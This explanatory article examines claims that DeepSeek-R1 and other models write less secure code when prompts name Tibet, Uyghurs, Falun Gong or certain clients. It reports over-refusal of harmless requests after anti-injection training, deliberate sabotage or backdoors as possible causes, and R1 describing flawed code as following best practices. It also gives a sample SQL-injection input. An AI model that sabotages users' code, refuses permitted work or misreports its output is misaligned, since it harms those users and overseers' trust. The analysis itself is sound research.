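# Why an AI model may write weaker code for some users without deliberate sabotage

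## What weaker code for particular users means

A large language model is a program that produces text, including computer code, by predicting what comes next after the text it receives. Programmers often describe a function in plain English and have the model write it. The quality of the code depends on the model and the difficulty of the task, but it can also depend on words in the request that have nothing to do with the task, such as the name of a region or a religious movement. In the best-known case, the American security firm CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code more often when its instructions mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong.

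Whether such a gap exists, what causes it, and whether anyone intended it are separate questions, and good evidence on one may be almost no help in answering the others. For example, a careful count of flaws can show that code got worse without showing why.

### Correctness, security and refusal

"Weaker" can mean that the code does not work, that it works but an attacker can abuse it, or that the model declines to write it.

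Researchers measure functional correctness by running the code on inputs whose correct outputs they already know. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) used 1,055 programming-contest problems and counted a program as correct only if it passed every hidden test. A program can pass every test and still be wrong, because a test suite can miss errors. De Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, prefer to call code that passes its tests "functionally plausible".

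Security concerns what happens when somebody feeds the program hostile input. Take a web page that looks up a customer's bank balance. A careless programmer builds the database query by pasting whatever the customer typed into the middle of a command:

```
query = "SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = '" + typed + "'"
run(query)
```

For a customer called tom this works. But a visitor can type `tom' or '1'='1` instead. The pasted text closes the quotation mark early and adds a condition of its own, so the command now requests every row where the name is tom or where 1 equals 1. That is every row in the table, and the visitor gets everybody's balance. The standard remedy in OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a software-security foundation, is the parameterised query:

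```
query = "SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = ?"
run(query, typed)
```

Here the database receives the command with a placeholder in it and the typed text separately. It treats the text purely as a value and searches for a customer whose name is literally `tom' or '1'='1`. Both versions return the right balance for tom, so both will pass a test that uses only ordinary names.

The vulnerability rate is the share of a model's code answers that a judge finds to contain a security flaw. The judge may be a person, a scanner that matches code against known bad patterns, a live attack on the running program, or another language model (an LLM judge). These methods can give very different results. De Moura and colleagues recount one benchmark's test of code from the assistant GitHub Copilot, in which a scanner found particular weaknesses in about 18% of samples and manual review found them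 in about 74%. A vulnerability rate therefore means little on its own, and any comparison needs to use the same judge for both rates.

The rate of insecure code also depends on which answers are counted. A function that does nothing is hard to attack, so a naive count would include it as secure. De Moura and colleagues therefore also compute the rate among working programs only. If 50 of 100 answers pass their tests and 15 of those 50 fail the attack, then 15% of all answers are working but insecure, while the rate among working code is 30%. Such flaws are common even on plain prompts. Among the newest flagship models of seven developers, the share of answers that worked but failed the attack ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures don't estimate the rate for programming in general, because the prompts did not ask for secure code and the tasks were ones that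 invite a particular mistake. Still, a flaw in code written for a Tibetan bank is not evidence that the model treats that bank differently until someone has counted the flaws in code written for other banks.

The refusal rate is the share of requests for which the model writes no code. It needs its own column because a refusal contains no code for a security judge to inspect. Refusals can also distort the other two measures. If a model refuses mostly the harder or more sensitive requests when a prompt mentions some group, the remaining answers come from easier tasks and may look better than they would across the full set of requests.

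One measure of code quality can change without the others. When Gupta and colleagues added descriptions of the user to their prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs became slightly less correct on average, but security scans showed no systematic pattern by type of user.

### The quality gap

A modifier is a phrase that has no bearing on the coding task, such as "based in Tibet". The matched baseline is the same prompt with only that phrase removed. The quality gap is then a subtraction:

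quality gap = rate with the modifier − rate for the matched baseline

The rate can be any of the three above. A positive gap means a worse result for the group if the rate measures vulnerabilities or refusals, and a better result if it measures correctness.

Matched prompts differ only in the detail being tested. If a researcher compares "write code for a bank based in Tibet" with "write code", any difference in the code might come from Tibet or from the bank, since a model may well write more cautious code for a bank. The proper comparison is with "write code for a bank".

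Suppose the vulnerability rate is 20% at baseline and 25% with the modifier. The absolute increase is 5 percentage points, or five more flawed answers in every hundred. The relative increase is 5 divided by 20, or 25%. Both figures are accurate, but they leave very different impressions. The same absolute increase is a larger relative increase when the baseline is lower. For example, a rise from 2% to 4% doubles the rate but adds only two flawed answers in every hundred.

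Chance enters too. Most services choose each piece of an answer partly at random, so the same prompt sent twice can return two different programs. With 100 independent answers on each side, the standard error of the difference between 20% and 25% is about 6 points, which is larger than the gap itself. With 2,000 on each side it falls to about 1.3 points, and a 5-point gap becomes hard to put down to luck. (Repeated answers to one task tend to resemble each other, so real experiments need more than this arithmetic suggests.)

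### What shapes an answer

During pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text and code and adjust its weights, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, to improve those predictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes pretraining on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months of computation. Much of the code comes from public projects of varying quality, and it includes both pasted and parameterised queries. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) notes that models trained on such code learn insecure habits along with secure ones. Pretraining also teaches the model which words tend to appear together, so the name of a place could affect the style of the code that follows it.

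Post-training turns this raw predictor into a usable assistant. Developers may train it further on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. For code, they may reward passing tests, which does not by itself reward resistance to attack. Developers also use post-training to decide what the model will decline to discuss. This is called compliance training when the aim is to satisfy political or legal rules on content. Post-training changes the same weights the model uses to write database queries, so training on one subject can change behaviour on another. An unintended change of this kind is called a spillover.

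The system prompt comes last and does not change the model's weights. It is text that the operator of a service places before the user's message, and users often never see it. It may contain standing instructions (be brief, write Python) or facts about the customer. Gupta and colleagues point out that assistants with memory and personalisation may add a user's background as context in this way. A modifier can therefore reach the model without the user having typed it. It lasts only as long as it stays in the prompt, whereas an association in the weights is present wherever the model is used.

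### Why irrelevant words can matter

A model writes in tokens, chunks of text about the size of a short word. If x is the whole prompt, system prompt included, and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the tokens of the answer, then the probability of the answer is

P(answer | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Every factor in the formula contains all of x, and nothing marks "parameterised query" as relevant and "Tibet" as irrelevant. Training generally teaches a model to give unhelpful words little influence, but some influence remains. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) treats this as a structural limitation, because once a distracting passage is in the prompt, it becomes part of the internal state from which the model generates everything afterwards.

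A small influence on one token can have a large effect on the code because each token becomes part of the context for the next. Imagine that after `WHERE name =`, a model writes the safe placeholder 80% of the time and an opening quotation mark 20% of the time. A stray phrase shifts these rates to 75% and 25%. After a quotation mark, the natural continuation is to paste in the user's text, so the vulnerability rate rises by five points. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026) gives a real example of this divergence, in which the same model wrote different programs for two wordings of one scheduling problem. One program put every task in a queue ordered by processing time, and the other kept a running clock and chose among the tasks already available.

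A prompt's wording can affect the code even when its meaning stays the same. *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which equivalent paraphrases of a description changed GitHub Copilot's output in nearly half of cases and affected correctness in 28%. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) tests smaller changes, replacing a single letter, three letters or one token of a coding prompt and then checking the security of the new code.

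But fragility alone does not create a quality gap between users. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put long strings of nonsense words in front of exam questions. GPT-5.4's average accuracy on one set of general-knowledge and reasoning questions fell by only 2.1 points. After a correction for sampling noise, accuracy fell by about 26 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions, but it rose on others, so the changes mostly cancelled out. The affected questions differed from model to model. These results are for exam questions rather than programs. If code behaves the same way, meaningless text will change which answers contain flaws and leave the overall rate of flaws roughly unchanged.

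A gap that holds across many tasks and always disadvantages the same group looks like more than random variation. A more likely explanation is that the model has learned some association with the words that identify the group. This inference is tentative, because nonsense words also sometimes changed an average score. With them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on one set of factual questions.

### Degrees of intent

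The same gap in code quality can have very different causes. At one extreme is the planted backdoor, where someone picks the victims and deliberately trains a model to write flawed code when a chosen phrase appears.

At the other extreme, nobody decided how the model should treat these users, and the developer may never have thought about the group. The training data may have contained worse code near certain place names, or the model may have learned a chance correlation between a word and worse code.

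A deliberate policy with an unintended effect on code falls between the two. Censorship may be one example, but policies with no political purpose can have the same effect. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) examines models with extra training against malicious instructions hidden in documents, which often contain words like "ignore" or "override". Under one such defence, models wrongly refused about 70% of harmless samples containing these words, including a line of documentation on how to ignore whitespace when comparing two files. Under another, models wrongly refused few samples of ordinary text, but between 45% and 65% when the text also contained security vocabulary. The developers wanted protection from attackers, but the training also blocked routine technical help because it taught the models to react to the words themselves.

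Much of the dispute over DeepSeek is about this middle case. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause. It thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its models specifically to write insecure code, and plausible that training to satisfy Chinese content rules left the model with negative associations for certain names. An article in Lawfare takes up that explanation. TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for* lists covert sabotage as a possibility, along with poorer training material from some regions. FDD's *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), a brief from a Washington research institute, leans towards intent, partly because the flaws entered only after the model had finished its visible reasoning. But CrowdStrike reported that pattern for refusals and not for flawed code, so the brief applies evidence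 about one behaviour to another.

Chinese law gives developers a reason to train for political compliance, so it is easy to believe that some deliberate policy exists. It is harder to tell whether that policy affected the code. Responsibility also depends on what the developer knew. A company that never tested for the side effect was careless, while one that measured it and released the model anyway knowingly let some users receive weaker code, even if it never set out to harm anyone. Researchers can't distinguish between these cases from a vulnerability rate alone.

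## The DeepSeek-R1 tests and the attempt to repeat them

The Washington Post was the first to describe CrowdStrike's experiment, on 16 September 2025, according to Stratfor's *DeepSeek's Chatbot Writes Code With More Security Flaws for Politically Sensitive Groups* (2025). CrowdStrike published its own account on 20 November, which described the method and reported a different selection of results. That account left out several figures the Post had published, including the one most needed for a fair comparison.

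### How CrowdStrike ran the test

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and published its weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. CrowdStrike tested the full 671-billion-parameter model without using DeepSeek's app or programming interface, so any filters on DeepSeek's servers could not have affected the answers. It also gave the same prompts to several other models, including a smaller distilled version of R1. CrowdStrike says the effects were often stronger in that version.

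The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten security categories, such as databases, web development and cryptography. They kept each task fixed and varied the system prompt, which always began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code". They then added a context (such as "for a cybersecurity company"), a geopolitical ending (such as "based in Taiwan"), both, or neither.

CrowdStrike counts 121 such configurations but does not explain the number. Its list contains 13 named organisations, 12 generic contexts (one of which is no context at all) and nine geopolitical endings (one of which is no ending). Combining every organisation and context with every ending would give 225 configurations, which is too many. The count works if the named organisations stood alone and only the generic contexts took endings:

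13 + (12 × 9) = 121

This is a reconstruction, but it fits the figures exactly. It also makes sense, since a prompt about a famous American retailer run by the Islamic State would be strange. CrowdStrike sent every prompt five times, so each configuration produced 250 answers (50 tasks × 5 runs) and each model received 30,250 prompts. If the reconstruction is right, an ending such as "based in Tibet" appeared with 12 contexts, for a total of 3,000 answers.

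The choice of endings limits what the experiment can show. The eight real ones mention the USA, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Tibet, the South China Sea disputes, the Uyghurs, Falun Gong (a spiritual movement that China bans) and the Islamic State. Only the USA is an ordinary place from the Chinese government's point of view, and the list has no others, such as Portugal or Bhutan, for comparison. If R1 writes worse code for Tibet, CrowdStrike's list can't show whether the reason is political sensitivity or whether R1 writes worse code for any small, remote place that seldom appears in technical text.

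An LLM judge then scored each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check the judge, a CrowdStrike employee scored 85 randomly chosen answers on the same scale. The judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.89. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are vulnerable with the share of vulnerable answers that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1.

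### What the two accounts reported

With no additions to the system prompt, R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases. This is close to the 16% that Uren (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* for one of the Western open models in the same test. When the system prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2%, an increase that CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. (Industrial control systems run machinery in places like factories and power stations.) CrowdStrike also reports statistically significant effects from several additions to the prompt, including mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet, but gives no rates for them. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, which the Western models almost always fulfilled.

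In one example, CrowdStrike asked R1 for PHP code to handle PayPal payments. With no added context, R1 wrote a secure program. When the system prompt mentioned a financial institution based in Tibet, R1 wrote secret values directly into the program, where anyone who reads the code can copy them, and handled user input unsafely. The code was also not valid PHP, although R1's answer described it as following "PayPal's best practices".

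One pair of answers is weak evidence that the phrase affected the code. If the phrase had no effect and R1 wrote flawed code 19% of the time either way, about 15 of every 100 random pairs would still match CrowdStrike's example, with a secure answer first and a flawed one second (0.81 × 0.19). Another 15 would show the opposite. The comparison also doesn't isolate the mention of Tibet, because the plain prompt left out the financial institution too.

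In a follow-up test that is harder to dismiss, CrowdStrike combined several of its trigger phrases in a longer request for a website. R1 produced a working site called "Uyghurs Unchained", with a sign-up form, a user database and an administrator's panel. It stored the passwords properly, in scrambled form, but never wrote code to check who was logged in, so any visitor could open the administrator's panel and read the users' data. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. In 35% of the versions, R1 scrambled the passwords badly or not at all. A request for a football fan club's website produced milder flaws.

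The fan club pattern recurred, whereas the PayPal example has no reported recurrence. However, CrowdStrike does not say how many times it repeated the fan club test, how often the code was flawed or how it worded the request. If the request did not ask for an administrator's panel, R1 had no panel to leave open.

Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes the Post's article at length. Requests for code to run industrial control systems were the riskiest kind even without a sensitive name, with flaws in 22.8% of answers. The figure was 42.1% when the request said the Islamic State would run the systems. Requests for Tibet, Taiwan or Falun Gong were "somewhat more apt" to get poor code. R1 refused 61% of requests for the Islamic State and 45% of those for Falun Gong, and it did not flatly refuse requests for any other group or region.

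| Addition to the system prompt | Answers with flaws | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | CrowdStrike |
| An industrial control system | 22.8% | Washington Post |
| An industrial control system in Tibet | 27.2% | CrowdStrike |
| An industrial control system run by the Islamic State | 42.1% | Washington Post |

Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, and other experts offered the Post three explanations. DeepSeek may be sabotaging code or withholding help on the Chinese government's orders. The training data may be uneven, with poorer or even tampered code from places like Tibet and Xinjiang and cleaner code from American projects. Or the model may infer that flawed code is the appropriate response when a prompt mentions a rebellious region, without being told to. In its November post, CrowdStrike thought an accidental effect of political training was more likely than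 sabotage. It suggested that this might be a case of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training produces bad behaviour well outside its subject.

Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* adds that the most secure code in the test was for American projects. Its writer wonders whether DeepSeek is trying to win American customers. The training-data explanation predicts the same result, so the result does little to show which explanation is right. DeepSeek had not answered the Post's request for comment. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Post that people had worried about this kind of thing "largely without evidence", which helps explain why one company's experiment attracted so much attention.

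The largest number in the table, for the Islamic State, is the least informative about Chinese politics, because nearly every government considers the group an enemy and Western models refuse to work for it too. Training a model from any country not to help terrorists could plausibly lower the quality of any help it still gives them.

### How strong is the Tibet result?

Going from 19% to 27.2% is a relative increase of 43%, or at most 47% if the 19% was rounded up, so "almost 50%" is generous. The choice of baseline matters far more. The 19% comes from prompts with no additions, whereas the Tibet prompt mentions both a control system and Tibet. The matched baseline is a control system with no location, for which the Post gives 22.8%. Against that figure, the gap shrinks from 8.2 percentage points to 4.4, and the relative increase from 43% to 19%. Roughly half of the headline effect seems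 to come from asking for a control system.

This comparison assumes that the Post and CrowdStrike used the same data and counted flaws the same way. The figures mildly support this assumption. With 250 answers, every rate must be a multiple of 0.4%, and both 27.2% (68 answers) and 22.8% (57 answers) are, though two random figures would both be multiples of 0.4% about one time in sixteen. The Islamic State's 42.1% is not a multiple of 0.4%, but 40 flawed answers out of 95 would give that rate, and 95 is close to what remains of 250 requests after R1 has refused 61% of them. If so, CrowdStrike left refusals out of its vulnerability rates, and the 42.1% is based only on the fewer than 100 requests that R1 fulfilled.

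Chance is a bigger problem. For two groups of 250 independent answers, the standard error of the difference between 19% and 27.2% is

√(0.19 × 0.81 / 250 + 0.272 × 0.728 / 250) ≈ 0.0375

or about 3.8 points. The 8.2-point gap is therefore about 2.2 standard errors wide. By the usual convention a gap of 2 counts as significant, because luck alone produces one that large only about one time in twenty. The matched gap of 4.4 points is only 1.1 standard errors, which luck produces about a quarter of the time.

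Even 2.2 standard errors is weaker evidence than it looks, because CrowdStrike tested 120 configurations against the plain prompt. If none of them had any effect, about six would still pass the one-in-twenty test by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. For 120 comparisons, this raises the threshold to about 3.5 standard errors, and the Tibet control-system result falls well short. The Islamic State result is much stronger, at about 3.4 standard errors when measured against ordinary control systems, even with only 95 answers.

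Picking an example after seeing the results makes this worse. The most extreme of many noisy measurements is usually extreme partly by luck, so it tends to overstate the true effect. Uren says the report "might be cherry-picking". He asks what happened with Taiwan, with Hong Kong, and with Tibet outside control systems, and assumes those results were less dramatic. The Post's phrase "somewhat more apt" suggests he is right.

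The effect may still be real. CrowdStrike gave R1 the same 50 tasks under every configuration, so an analyst with the individual scores could compare the results for each task across configurations. Some tasks tend to produce flawed code whatever the system prompt contains. Comparing results task by task removes that source of variation, so it might show the gap more clearly than the calculation above.

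Pooling would help even more. Comparing the 3,000 answers that mention Tibet with the 3,000 that have the same contexts and no ending would reduce the standard error to about one percentage point, with rates near 20%. A gap of three or four points would then be hard to attribute to luck, even after a correction for eight endings. All 3,000 answers still come from 50 tasks, so the result might not hold for other kinds of programming. CrowdStrike may well have pooled its results, since its statement that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong significantly worsen the code reads like a pooled result. But its post gives no pooled rate, does not name the statistical test and does not mention any correction for multiple comparisons. The published example is too weak to support the general claim, and the post does not include the data that might support it.

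### What an LLM judge can get wrong

All of these percentages depend on the judge. It was wrong on eight of 85 answers, an accuracy of 91%, and with a sample of that size its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 83% to 95%.

With eight mistakes, an F1 score of 0.89 means the judge correctly flagged between 31 and 34 answers. The human must then have marked between 31 and 42 of the 85 as vulnerable, or 36% to 49%, which is about twice R1's baseline rate of 19%. The higher rate may be because the sample included weaker models, or because some middling scores counted as vulnerable in the check but not in the main results. CrowdStrike doesn't give the score at which an answer counts as vulnerable, and it refers to "vulnerable code" in one place and "severe vulnerabilities" in another. This makes its rates hard for others to reproduce.

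Mistakes that occur at the same rates on both sides of a comparison shrink a real gap and do not create a false one. Suppose the judge catches 90% of flawed answers and wrongly flags 8% of sound ones. A real gap of 10 points would then be measured as 8.2 points (10 × (0.90 − 0.08)). If this were the only problem with the judge, CrowdStrike's figures would understate the effect.

The judge can create a false gap if it treats the groups differently. It is a language model, so irrelevant words can affect its output too. If it is told that some code is for an organisation in Tibet, it may factor in the risk of hackers working for a hostile government and mark the same code more severely. About four in five of R1's answers are sound. If the mention of Tibet raised the judge's false-alarm rate by 5 points, the measured vulnerability rate would therefore rise by about 4 points, almost the whole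 of the matched gap, with no change in the code.

CrowdStrike does not say whether the judge saw the system prompt. Hiding the prompt would help but would not be enough, because the code may also contain clues. For example, the "Uyghurs Unchained" website shows its subject on the page. A careful test would replace such names with neutral ones before scoring, then check that the judge gives the same program the same score under either name. The 85 human-scored answers can't show whether such clues affected the judge's scores. Even if all of them came from R1, only about eight would have mentioned Tibet, and the human scorer may have seen the names too.

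### The attempt by Kroiz and Singh

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, Kroiz and Singh report that they tried four approaches and could not reproduce the effect. They did the work in MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers.

They began with a small version of CrowdStrike's design. They took two of its prominent triggers and a control, ran 20 tasks five times under each, and had an LLM judge score the answers from 1 to 5. They saw no noticeable difference. Next they replaced the scale with a yes-or-no question suited to each task, such as whether the code was open to SQL injection (the attack on the bank's database query described earlier). Such a question is easier to judge because it concerns only one known mistake. The triggers still made no noticeable difference.

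They then tested whether R1 became a worse programmer in ways unrelated to security. They used problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest tasks, and wrote others in the style of SWE-bench, in which a model must fix faults in existing software. R1 solved these normally, even when the prompt said the user worked for a Falun Gong company that supplied control systems to water plants, promoted the movement's ideology and wanted to take over its Chinese competitors.

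Last, they ran the two triggers and the control on 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a security benchmark that Meta and CrowdStrike built. It scores code with a pattern-matching scanner rather than an LLM judge, which a name could sway. They again found no noticeable difference.

Four failures sound like strong evidence against CrowdStrike, but the experiments were small. Statisticians call a study's chance of detecting a real effect its power, and 80% is a common target. To detect a difference between 19% and 27.2% with that power, at the usual one-in-twenty threshold, each condition needs

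7.85 × (0.19 × 0.81 + 0.272 × 0.728) / 0.082² ≈ 410 answers

where 7.85 is the constant for that combination of power and threshold. Kroiz and Singh had 100 per condition in their first experiment. If CrowdStrike's two figures were exactly right, an experiment of that size would miss the difference about seven times in ten. The matched gap, 22.8% against 27.2%, would need about 1,500 answers per condition. CrowdStrike's own 250 would detect the larger gap only about 60% of the time.

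The 282 benchmark samples come closer. The power would be a little under two-thirds with one answer to each sample per condition and the same two rates as before. But a scanner can miss many flaws that a person would catch, as happened with the Copilot code, and those missed flaws can't contribute to a gap.

The first experiment's high baseline also made an effect hard to detect. Kroiz and Singh counted an answer as vulnerable if the judge scored it 3 or higher, and about 85% of R1's answers met that threshold even without a trigger. That left little room for a trigger to make things worse. CrowdStrike's increase from 19% to 27.2% multiplies the odds of a flaw by about 1.6, but the same change in odds would raise 85% only to 90%. With 100 answers on each side, the sample was too small to reliably detect a five-point difference.

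Readers of the post found the 85% figure hard to believe. One first suspected a problem with the tasks or the grader, but after looking through R1's answers concluded that the code really was that insecure. Kroiz and Singh acknowledge that the tasks may have been too hard or the judge's instructions poor, and say they have no background in security.

The kind of task can explain much of the difference in failure rates between tests. Veracode (2026), a company that sells code-scanning tools, tested 18 models and found that on average they avoided SQL injection 84% of the time but cross-site scripting only 18% of the time. Cross-site scripting is a flaw in which a web page displays a visitor's text without neutralising it, so an attacker can plant a script that runs in other people's browsers. One of the tasks that Kroiz and Singh used asks for a page that shows a visitor's search term, where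 this mistake is easy to make. Almost any model would have a very high baseline failure rate on a list with many such tasks. DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro failed 41% of Veracode's tests with no sensitive names involved. Rates of 19%, 41% and 85% from different tests could therefore all be correct.

The difference in refusals is harder to explain. In CrowdStrike's tests, R1 refused 45% of requests for Falun Gong. In Kroiz and Singh's SWE-bench-style tasks, it began to refuse only after they described the company as affiliated with "a Falun Gong terrorist group". A small sample can't account for this, because at a refusal rate of 45%, the chance of ten requests in a row going through is about 1 in 400. The two set-ups must have differed in some way that may also have affected the code.

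The different prompts and tasks may be enough to explain the different results, but the copy of the model could also matter. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several models' answers to 100 questions on subjects that are sensitive in China. Answers from the released version of R1 diverged clearly from those of the mostly Western comparison models, but answers from a copy hosted by Amazon Web Services did not. The two copies were nearly indistinguishable on politically sensitive American subjects. The questions were about politics, so the result does not show that the hosted copy writes better code for Tibet. Still, anyone repeating CrowdStrike's test through a commercial host should first check that the copy refuses Falun Gong requests at about the original rate. If it doesn't, finding no gap in code quality would be weak evidence about the model that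 CrowdStrike tested.

Kroiz and Singh say that CrowdStrike left out many details needed for a replication and that their own failure to replicate may be due to their approach. They published it to warn others who might try, and do not claim to have refuted CrowdStrike's finding. Their results are evidence against a large effect that appears whenever someone mentions Falun Gong or Tibet, but they are compatible with a modest effect, or with one that appears only under conditions close to CrowdStrike's.

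### Tests of newer models

R1 was almost two years old by October 2026, and DeepSeek had released several successors. Results for R1 don't necessarily apply to those models, because each had its own training.

*What's in America's Code?* (2026), by the American consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, is the closest thing to a repeat on a newer DeepSeek model. Booz Allen tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, three other Chinese models and the American Claude Opus 4.6 in May 2026. Its technical appendix shows that it clearly drew on CrowdStrike's test. The system prompt opens with the same words, and the tasks include PHP code for PayPal payments and a website with user accounts and an administrator's panel. The 27 trigger conditions include a financial institution based in Tibet, a Uyghur human rights group and a Falun Gong organisation. Booz Allen also added harmless controls that CrowdStrike's main test lacked,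 such as a local restaurant and a hobby photographer.

Booz Allen could have answered much of the question about Tibet with this design, but it did not publish a vulnerability rate for each trigger. It did report the effect of describing the client as an American government agency. On a request for an internal administrator's console, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130%, MiniMax M2.5's by 20% and V4-Pro's by 5%. Kimi K2.5's did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%. Booz Allen repeated its key tests up to 15 times per scenario, which is too few to distinguish a 5% change from no change.

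The number of scored answers is also low. Booz Allen made 3,389 test runs but scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities, and it attributes the shortfall to refusals. Even if every scored answer had come from the 27 trigger conditions, there would be an average of only seven or eight for each trigger on each model. It also seems odd that refusals alone would account for the 70% of runs that weren't scored. On the politically sensitive tasks, where refusals should be most common, the five models' average refusal rates ranged from 2% to 80%, with a mean of about 35%.

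V4-Pro refused 8% of those tasks, the lowest rate of the four Chinese models. The difference from R1's 45% doesn't show that DeepSeek has relaxed its restrictions, because the requests were different. Booz Allen's were imaginary projects for American agencies on subjects that Beijing objects to, while CrowdStrike's were ordinary tasks with Falun Gong in the system prompt. In one case that Booz Allen prints, V4-Pro still refused to build the website for a Falun Gong organisation, citing China's ban as a ground in its visible reasoning.

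Booz Allen says it has no proof of intentional flaws and calls its results a snapshot from a single experiment. It also recommends that the American government ban Chinese models from government work, so its reading of the evidence supports a policy it advocates.

In October 2026 the Israeli security start-up Hirundo reported that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote vulnerable code more often for an American defence contractor than for a Chinese one. According to *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, 70% of the applications written for the American contractor had vulnerabilities, against 59% for the Chinese one. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) gives the relative increase as 19%. The gap disappeared after Hirundo modified the model. Hirundo has an interest in that outcome, since it says it can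 remove political bias from Qwen. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reports that it was preparing to publish a "Westernized" version.

Hirundo's result makes it more believable that a model's code can vary with the client's identity, and it agrees in direction with Booz Allen's figure for the same model. It isn't a replication of CrowdStrike's finding, because Hirundo tested a different developer's model and compared two countries' defence contractors. Without a rate for a contractor of no stated nationality, it's unclear whether the 11-point difference comes from worse code for Americans, better code for Chinese clients, or both.

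## Training data shaped by information controls

A government that controls its country's newspapers and websites can influence a language model without any contact with the developer, because developers collect much of their training text by crawling the public web. The crawl picks up what state outlets published but not what censors removed. If most pages about a religious movement call it a dangerous cult, a model pretrained on them will tend to predict hostile words after the movement's name. There is good evidence for this effect, but it comes from models' answers to political questions. The effect would explain CrowdStrike's result only if those hostile associations also led the model to write insecure code.

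### From censorship to web text

China has blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia since May 2015, and internet users there mostly use Baidu Baike, the search company Baidu's encyclopedia, instead. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) explains that Baidu Baike reviews every edit before publishing it and requires editors to register under their real names. Pages on sensitive subjects, such as national leaders, may cite only government media. Some subjects have no page, including the "June 4th Incident", a Chinese name for the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. Yet Baidu Baike had 16 million entries in 2019, 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia, which makes it attractive as training data.

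To see whether the censorship affects what a program learns, Yang and Roberts compared word embeddings from the two encyclopedias. An embedding is a list of numbers for each word (300 of them in this case), which an algorithm chooses so that words used in similar company get similar lists. In simplified form, the tone of a word is then a subtraction:

tone of "democracy" = similarity to "stability" − similarity to "chaos"

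Yang and Roberts used many words on each side so that no single pair decided the result. The same algorithm produced significantly different associations from the two encyclopedias for democracy, freedom, collective action, and people and events in Chinese history. Yang and Roberts also trained classifiers to judge whether news headlines were positive or negative, using identical examples and changing only the embeddings. The classifiers disagreed significantly about headlines on these subjects.

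Language models learn from much larger crawls, of which state media is usually a small part. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of pages from state-run or state-funded news outlets in FineWeb, a public collection of web text for training models. These outlets supplied only 0.2% of the Chinese-language pages. The share can be far larger in languages with little web text, such as Uyghur, where it was 17.8%.

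The 17.8% figure for Uyghur covers all state media, not only text written by the Chinese government. Li and colleagues count independent public broadcasters like the BBC as state media, and about 58% of the Uyghur state media pages came from outlets they label state-controlled. Since 2025, that label has also covered the American agency that runs Radio Free Asia.

In English, state media supplied 0.19% of all pages in 2025. State-controlled outlets accounted for 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp rise at the end of that period to publishers that disallowed web crawlers. Independent outlets did this much more than controlled ones to protect their journalism from AI companies, which left state-controlled outlets with a larger share.

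Some governments may be trying to influence training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which documents a multilingual model, describes a network of pro-Russian websites that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to flood training data than to reach readers. The model's developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of their own data. But a government that wants models to repeat its opinions may not intend or foresee any effect on the code they write.

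### How state media changes a model's answers

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, July 2026) reports six studies that trace the influence of state media from training text to models' answers. The studies began with about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Most came from newspapers that had printed text on government orders, and the rest came from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas.

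In the first study, Waight and colleagues looked for this material in CulturaX, an open training collection with about 189 million Chinese-language documents. They counted two documents as a match when they shared enough five-word sequences that human readers generally suspected copying. They matched 3.1 million of the Chinese-language documents, or 1.64%, which is about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia's website. Documents about soccer or the weather matched at close to the average rate, but those that mentioned political leaders and institutions matched at rates between 3% and 24%.

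Only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Other websites had repeated the official wording, so a developer who blocked every state outlet would still take in much of the text. This repetition also helps explain why Li and colleagues, who counted only pages on the outlets' own sites, found a much lower share.

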